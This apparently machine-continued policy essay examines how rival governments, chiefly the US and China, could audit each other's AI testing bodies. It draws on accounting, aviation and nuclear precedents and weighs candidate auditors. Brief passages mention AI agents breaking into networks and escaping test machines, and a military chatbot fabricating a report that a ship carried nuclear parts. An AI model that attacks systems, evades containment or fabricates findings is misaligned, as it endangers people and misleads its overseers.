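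The board's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, visited China in October. He spent four days there, watched inspections in Shanghai and met the head of China's securities regulator and a vice-minister of finance, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). It was the first visit to the mainland by a head of the board since the agreement took effect. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the American side said it would not lower its standards and that continued full access remained essential.

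#### How far the precedent goes

The agreement seems to have worked for four years, including during some very bad periods in US–China relations. This suggests that the two governments can sometimes let each other see sensitive files.

The threat of a trading ban was a major reason China accepted the agreement. The Chinese companies wanted American investors' money, and Washington could cut them off from it. China's securities regulator said in August 2022 that the agreement lets each side inspect relevant audit firms in the other's jurisdiction, but the threatened ban put pressure only on China. An AI agreement would need something that each side wanted as badly from the other.

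The most sensitive companies could also leave. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would delist from New York. They gave other reasons, such as cost, but delisting also means the PCAOB can't inspect their future audits. It would do more harm if an AI laboratory doing secret military work left an audit system, because its models would be among those a rival worried about most.

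The PCAOB also inspects private audit firms, but not the Chinese regulators who supervise them. A similar arrangement for AI would give the United States the right to check the work of the auditors at a Chinese laboratory, but not to open the files of a Chinese testing body.

### The 2026 Parallel Audit on AI

National audit offices have already worked together on AI, each examining its own government. Israel led the work for *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), from EUROSAI, the European organisation of these offices. The other participants were Albania, Estonia, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland.

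The offices chose nine topics by vote, including national strategies, budgets, security and staffing. They turned these into more than 92 questions, which they worked on between May 2024 and December 2025. Some questions needed a yes or no, some a number, and some a longer answer that the organisers sorted into common categories. Not every office could get an answer to every question.

The audits found that governments were adopting AI faster than they could supervise it. Every country reported having a body responsible for oversight, but only about half had published guidelines for using AI, and fewer than half had a clearly defined AI budget. All were short of AI experts. Governments knew about security risks such as data leaks but didn't consistently report having mandatory cybersecurity rules.

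An AI testing body could have all of these faults, especially the shortage of experts. But none of the nine topics was the detection of dangerous capabilities, and the United States, Britain and China did not take part.

Even simple comparisons caused trouble. The text names six countries with approved AI strategies and says Albania is still drafting one, but the accompanying chart puts seven of the twelve countries (58 percent) in the category for dedicated strategies. The chart seems to count Albania's unfinished draft as a strategy, yet it puts Lithuania's unapproved draft in a separate category. If auditors from friendly countries can be inconsistent about which countries have a strategy, American and Chinese auditors will need very careful definitions of what it means to have "tested" a model.

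The format's great advantage is that no country has to show its files to foreigners, but each has to trust the other countries' auditors. Six countries' offices had contributed individual audit reports to the appendix, but five hadn't confirmed that they would publish theirs.

### What carries over to AI

Several working methods from these fields would need little change:

| Field | Method | Use for an AI detection system |
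|---|---|---|
| **Aviation** | Record a refusal or an evasive answer as a finding | Report how often a testing body withheld a file, and on what grounds |
| **Aviation** | Invite foreign regulators to review a serious failure | Examine jointly how both countries' systems handled an AI attack that crossed the border |
| **Health** | Time the response to real events | Measure the days from an agent's first break-in to the warning the victim's government receives |
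| **Nuclear material** | Word the conclusion to match the access | Separate "the declared models passed" from "there are no undeclared models" |
| **Accounting** | Ask first for what the other side used to refuse | Request the most sensitive permitted files early, before relying on a promise of access |
| **Parallel Audit** | Have each country's auditors answer the same questions | Compare American and Chinese testing bodies without exchanging files |

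The standards themselves are harder to apply to AI. An ICAO auditor can check a regulator against detailed rules that governments have developed over decades. In AI, even institutes that cooperate with each other have got different scores from the same test.

AI also has fewer things to count. The nearest equivalent of plutonium is the computer chip. Harack and colleagues point out that chips, as physical assets, are easier to control than data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI. But the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same, whereas better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous model. If the requirement halved every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years, far below a limit that negotiators had set at 10²⁶. Unlike plutonium, a trained model can also be copied any number of times.

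AI audit files may also be more sensitive than financial ones at the time of inspection. An American inspector usually reads a Chinese company's working papers after the company has published the accounts they support. The files an AI auditor most needs may describe an unreleased model that a rival would want to steal.

Finally, the older systems are based on the assumption that little changes between visits. Aircraft stay in service for decades, and the three years between South Africa's 2023 audit and its follow-up mission did no obvious harm. An AI testing body might have to replace nearly all its tests in that time. ICAO supplements its audits with continuous monitoring, and an AI auditor would have to rely on such monitoring much more.

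Harack and colleagues think agreements on AI that resemble older ones, such as those on civilian nuclear energy, are about as easy to verify as the originals. But they think agreements to detect and respond to AI emergencies can't be verified today, and only might be verifiable after five years of serious effort.

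## What obstructs audits between rival states, and who could carry them out?

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to talk regularly about AI and to warn each other about incidents. As of early December, no reported agreement lets either government audit the other's detection system or verify claims about it.

### Where the talks stand

In Beijing in May, Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue but didn't formalise it, according to The Straits Times. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Xi made a state visit to Washington a few days later, and both governments then published lists of what they had agreed.

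China's list of outcomes agreed with the United States, in Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), includes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House published the same commitments in a fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Both governments have therefore promised in writing to meet and set up a channel, but they haven't promised to show each other any test results.

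Most of what else is known about the talks comes from officials' remarks. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). No other public statement from the talks comes as close to the subject of audits. But a country can share its testing methods without revealing whether it used them on any particular model.

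Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, while the United States had yet to publish its own, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that both men wanted at least minimum limits on AI, but when asked what the minimum was, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*.

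After returning to Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent then told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included this agreement. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

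It isn't clear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, expected it to be held in Shenzhen. Neither government appears to have published an account of a session separate from the presidents' meeting, though specialists may have met in private.

Xinhua reported that the American and Chinese armed forces agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". By early December they apparently still hadn't finished it, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two armed forces have discussed unsafe encounters at sea for years, so an agreement about secret AI tests will probably take much longer.

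Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investor site, relays a South China Morning Post report that AI regulation is on the agenda.

### Classified tests

Because the American cyber tests are classified, a Chinese auditor could not see the questions or the threshold. In September, the NSA, which applies that threshold, and two other American agencies accused Chinese AI companies of stealing from American models. The NSA is unlikely to show its files to the Chinese government, which would probably not accept the test results without checking them.

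If a test question relies on an unpublished software flaw, the NSA could show the question to a foreign auditor after the maker has fixed the flaw and users have updated their software. Fixing and updating might take a year or more.

An American inspector with a security clearance could audit the classified part and publish a short conclusion, such as "the NSA applied the same threshold to all nine models it tested." Chinese officials would have little reason to believe an inspector they had never heard of, but they might give more weight to one who had publicly criticised the NSA.

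### Secrecy and data-export law

Chinese law creates a similar problem for an American auditor. The Data Security Law of 2021 bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without official approval. CAISI is neither, but a Chinese laboratory would probably ask permission before handing over its test logs. The revised state-secrets law, in force since May 2024, also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", which aren't state secrets but could do some harm if they leaked. A testing body's draft reports could easily qualify.

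American export law can apply even when nothing leaves the country. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in its own office, the law treats this as an export to China. A visiting auditor might therefore need a licence even to view such technology on a screen.

China may also soon tighten its export rules. Its new controls on certain robots take effect on 29 December, and Reuters expects restrictions on selected AI products to follow, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami*. If those restrictions covered model weights or testing software, an American body might no longer be able to count on downloading every leading Chinese model.

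Governments can change these rules when they want to, as China did when it opened its accounting files to American inspectors. An AI agreement would need written permission specifying which kinds of files an auditor could see, who could see them, and where. Without that permission, an engineer could be committing a crime by answering an auditor's question honestly.

### Who gets access to the models?

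In June 2026, the US government used export controls to limit foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. By late July, Britain's AISI was running Mythos 5 with Anthropic's filters against cyber misuse switched off. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

Anthropic had reasons to treat AISI and a think tank differently. AISI is a British government body that had tested Anthropic's models since 2024, and Britain is a close American ally. A think tank can't promise what the Chinese state would do with anything it learned, and it can't act on a bad result.

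The refusal therefore doesn't show that Anthropic would turn down every Chinese tester. An official Chinese testing body could ask for much less, such as running its own questions on Anthropic's computers while Anthropic's staff watched. Anthropic would find that request harder to dismiss, although it might still need the US government's permission to agree.

Even an ally can't count on access, since Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI before the model's release in September. An agreement between governments would do little to secure access if the company could still refuse.

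The trade dispute also affects the secure hardware that might solve the problem. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The department was targeting Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad, but a Chinese testing body running a secret test inside an American enclave would also be using an advanced chip remotely. The department might therefore have to write an exception for audits.

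### Knowledge that helps build what it detects

To find out whether a model can break into a network, testers give it good tools and clear instructions and let it retry when it fails. An attacker would do the same, so a government that shared its best methods for testing cyber capabilities would also share a fairly good guide to using a model as a weapon.

The methods can also help a developer improve a model. If a test has an automatic scorer, a company can train a model to raise its score, so a hard test of hacking skill is also training material for a hacker. This is a good reason to keep the test itself secret, but it doesn't apply equally to everything a testing body knows:

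- Forms for reporting incidents, methods for keeping logs and ways to stop agents escaping from a test machine help a defender much more than an attacker.
- Descriptions of how a body grades biology answers carry some risk, because they show which steps of a dangerous procedure matter most.
- Working attack tools and full sets of biology questions carry the most risk, and an auditor would rarely need to take them home.

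Bessent's "best practices" could cover any of these. The first kind would be a sensible place to start. AISI's account of how its agents misbehaved in July already contains several lessons a Chinese testing body could use.

### Accusations of model copying

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of doing this in "malicious campaigns", probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation "groundless".

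The dispute makes audits harder because auditing a model can look like copying it. Auditors and copiers both send the model many difficult questions and save the answers. An auditor may also want the safeguards turned off and access to the model's written reasoning. An American company would worry that a Chinese auditor was collecting training data.

However, copying a large model's general abilities usually takes far more answers than an audit would collect. A test with 100 questions, repeated ten times, produces 1,000 answers. The two sides could agree on a maximum number of questions and leave the answers on the host's computers, so the auditor would take away scores and notes but no transcripts.

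The accusation hasn't stopped the talks. Huxiu points out that China attended the September meeting less than two weeks later, and that the American trade representative had said chip export controls weren't on the agenda. Both governments seem able to keep some disputes out of the talks, but distillation would be hard to avoid in a discussion about access to models.

### Divided authority

Neither Bessent, who runs the Treasury, nor He Lifeng, who is best known for economic policy, runs a testing body. In the United States, an audit agreement would also need the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI; the NSA, which controls the classified tests; and the White House group that now runs much of the country's AI policy.

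The officials in these offices differ on how to deal with China. KJZZ describes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as favouring the sale of American chips to China and Bessent as more hawkish. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supports dialogue with China but says it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said Beijing recognises that American agencies have "different practices", according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. He was talking about chips, but a Chinese negotiator who saw the Commerce Department restrict access to chips three days before a friendly summit might also wonder whether an American promise about audits would bind every agency.

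China has a similar problem because several ministries share oversight of AI. As of late September, it hadn't clearly said who would handle the incident channel, according to Huxiu. Until someone is assigned, an American official with urgent news about a rogue AI agent might not know which ministry to call.

The companies aren't part of the talks either. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told The Straits Times that the private sector's absence is a key weakness of the proposed alert system. Governments can't warn each other about incidents they don't know about, and companies may be slow to report them. OpenAI took at least ten days to tell the Australian government about the intrusion there.

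### No agreed threshold or definition

Governments don't sort models in the same way. The European Union would presume that a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, but the same model would fall below the threshold for the strictest duties in Illinois. In China, the binding checks would depend mostly on whether the public could use the model. If an auditor asked all three governments whether they had tested "every advanced model", each could answer honestly about a different set of models.

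The word "incident" is just as unsettled, because the White House didn't define it in the fact sheet. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it's unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other.

Huxiu, citing CNN, reports that in spring 2026 analysts at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to help assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found that it had no basis. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it wasn't familiar with the matter.

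The ship doesn't count as an "incident" if the word only covers AI agents breaking into somebody's computers, even though the mistake could have led to an armed clash. A broader definition, covering any AI failure that endangers the other country's people, would include the ship but might not have required a call to Beijing about the attack on Hugging Face. The US military would probably resist the broader definition, because the military would have to tell China how it uses AI in intelligence work.

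Huxiu reports that the two governments also hadn't agreed on who would judge whether a threat to national security was serious, or on whether one side could set the threshold for notification alone. It says China insists on reciprocity.

Rival governments could begin to define a reportable incident by comparing examples. Each could take the same ten invented cases, write down separately whether it would report them, and then compare answers. The cases on which they agreed would become the first version of the definition. An auditor needs this definition because nobody can count the incidents a government failed to report until the two sides know which ones it should have reported.

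They should also test the channel. In 1999, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. An unannounced practice call would show within an hour whether anyone answers, without giving away any secrets.

### What should the two governments try first?

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace favours a parallel approach, in which each country would make its own AI safer. This could build confidence without requiring trust. A great advantage is that neither country needs the other's permission to start. Each also has its own reasons to stop its AI agents attacking hospitals or banks, so it would have less reason to cheat. But neither country could see what the other was doing, so each would still have to plan for the worst.

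MacCarthy and Schonander favour technical exchange, kept separate from negotiation. Testers from both countries could compare what they know about shared dangers without first agreeing on concessions, which might protect the exchange from the wider dispute over chips and trade. Bessent's plan to swap testing practices is similar. But an exchange doesn't oblige anyone to answer awkward questions. If an American asked what the Chinese authorities had done about a particular model that failed a biology test, the Chinese side could decline to answer.

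Dong Ting of Tsinghua University would have states establish proof before they try to build trust, starting with pre-release tests and tamper-evident records. This order makes sense for two governments that suspect each other, because good records remain useful when relations get worse. But agreeing on the tests, choosing the hardware and deciding who keeps the records all require some cooperation before any proof exists.

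Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wants agreements that constrain both sides. If the United States slowed its laboratories in return for a vague Chinese promise, it could lose its lead and be no safer. But an equal constraint is hard to define. Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up, and freezing both countries at their current levels would leave the United States ahead. McGuire's condition also depends on verification. As long as neither side can check the other's compliance, an opponent of any deal could cite the condition as a reason to sign nothing.

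Others want a treaty that includes verification. Researchers at MIRI published a draft in November 2025 for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk, and require monitoring of large groups of AI chips. MIRI's researchers believe that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, and on that view voluntary steps are far too weak. If they are right about the danger, such a treaty would be justified despite the enormous sacrifices it would require.

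The strongest objection to the treaty is that it relies on equipment that nobody has shown can withstand a determined state, and governments would have to accept that equipment everywhere. The treaty would also require a very different American policy. Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. Some members of Congress disagree. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence, but she was asking Congress for domestic action.

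Sheehan's approach seems the most likely to produce results in the next year because it needs the least agreement. It would be much more useful if each country also described its system in checkable claims and kept the evidence, so that auditors could examine it later if relations improved.

### When should a public body lead the audit?

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, drew on nine auditing regimes in other industries to work out who should audit advanced AI. They found that the right division of work between public and private bodies depends heavily on the industry. For AI, they recommend that public bodies be directly involved in audits because the risks are high, the information is sensitive and a company's safety claims are expensive to check.

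Under one proposal, public bodies would take part in safety-critical tests that need deep access to a model, such as to its weights or internal workings. Private auditors could handle tests that need only the model's answers, along with audits of a company's management and security. The state would oversee these auditors.

This division would work quite well across borders. A private firm could check whether a Chinese laboratory's staff had followed their escalation procedure, which would reveal little about the model. A government body would run the biology test with safeguards off. But Stein and colleagues were writing about audits of companies. When the testing body is the one being audited, a public auditor from the same government may have the same reasons to protect secrets and avoid embarrassment.

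Staffing would also be a problem. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI. CAISI's $10 million a year would pay for 50 people at $200,000 each, with nothing left for computers, and CAISI couldn't spare many of them to audit China.

### Six possible auditors

| Auditor | Access | Skill | Neutrality | Acceptability |
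|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The rival's testing body** | Open models without permission; very little else | High at CAISI; unclear in China | None, though its own government believes it | Very low for closed models and case files |
| **A third country** | Whatever both sides grant | High in Britain, good in Singapore | Depends on the country's alliances | Fair for a country that both sides trust |
| **The network of testing bodies** | Shared logs among members | High | Low in Chinese eyes, since China isn't a member | Low in Beijing |
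| **A UN-linked organisation** | None at present | Would have to hire nearly everyone | The best on paper | Low in Washington |
| **Private firms** | Good at some American laboratories | High, but few people | Clients and home governments can put pressure on them | Moderate for company audits, low for government files |
| **Paired national teams** | Each team sees its own country's secrets | Depends on the weaker team | Low for each team alone | Probably the highest |

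A rival state's testing body has the strongest motive to audit thoroughly, and its own government would believe its findings. It is a good choice for open models, which it can already test. To audit closed models and government files, it would need access to information that its country's intelligence service wants to steal.

#### A third country

Britain has the most experience, but its access to American models weakens its claim to be a neutral auditor. A Chinese official would see Britain as an ally of the United States with access that Anthropic had denied to a Chinese think tank.

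The British government wants a larger role. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to agree an AI safety "pact" at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. He would need approval from both the United States and China, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays a Politico analysis. Few people know what form the pact would take, and nobody has reported that it would include audits.

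Singapore looks more promising. Its testing body has evaluated a closed Google model without seeing the weights, and Singapore led part of the largest joint testing exercise and has good relations with both countries. But it is small and trades heavily with both. If its auditors found that China had hidden a dangerous model, Singapore's government would have to decide whether to publish the finding and risk angering China. The agreement could make this easier by requiring the auditors to send every report to both rival governments at the same time, without needing a Singaporean minister's approval.

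#### International organisations

The network of testing bodies has the skills to carry out these audits and has already worked through many differences in method. But it would first have to admit China, and China would have to decide which body to send. China would probably use its membership to promote its own interests, as CAISI says it will promote American interests, and the joint exercises might then become much less candid.

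A UN-linked organisation would be the obvious choice to run an audit that covered every country. The UN has a scientific panel on AI, but it assesses research and can't inspect anyone. A new inspectorate would need money, experts and legal rights of access, and Kratsios has already rejected what he calls "a globalist scheme of control". A UN-linked organisation might still have a small role that Washington could tolerate, such as storing the sealed codes of each country's tests and thresholds.

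#### Private firms

Private evaluators such as METR have had more access to American AI laboratories than any foreign government has. They could audit American companies and give China a summary. But METR is American, its access depends on the companies, and an American court could order it to keep quiet or hand over its notes. A Chinese firm that audited Chinese companies for the United States would have the same problems. Large accounting firms work in both countries, but they would have to hire technical staff.

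#### Paired national teams

In a paired audit, American auditors with clearance would examine the American system, and Chinese auditors would examine the Chinese one. Both teams would answer the same questions. Each team would also choose which files the other had to examine, but would not see their contents.

Suppose the American body tested 14 models last year and officials softened the findings on two of them. The Chinese team picks five of the 14 files at random for the American auditors to trace. There are 2,002 ways to choose five files from 14, and 792 ways to choose five from the 12 that were not softened. The chance of picking at least one softened file is 1 − 792/2,002, or about 60 percent. If the Chinese team could pick eight files, the chance would rise to about 84 percent.

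Those figures hold only if the American auditors would report what they found. If they were part of the cover-up, the Chinese team could pick all 14 files and learn nothing. The two governments could reduce this risk by letting a Singaporean auditor sit in on a few of the cases, which the Chinese team would choose at the last minute. To hide a case, the American auditors would then have to lie in front of a witness or hope that the Chinese team chose others.

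China would also need a team that could contradict a ministry, and its National Audit Office may not be independent enough. American inspectors general have more formal independence, but the president can remove them. A paired audit would be more credible if both governments promised not to dismiss their lead auditors before the reports were finished, and if each team could tell the other when someone denied it access to a file.
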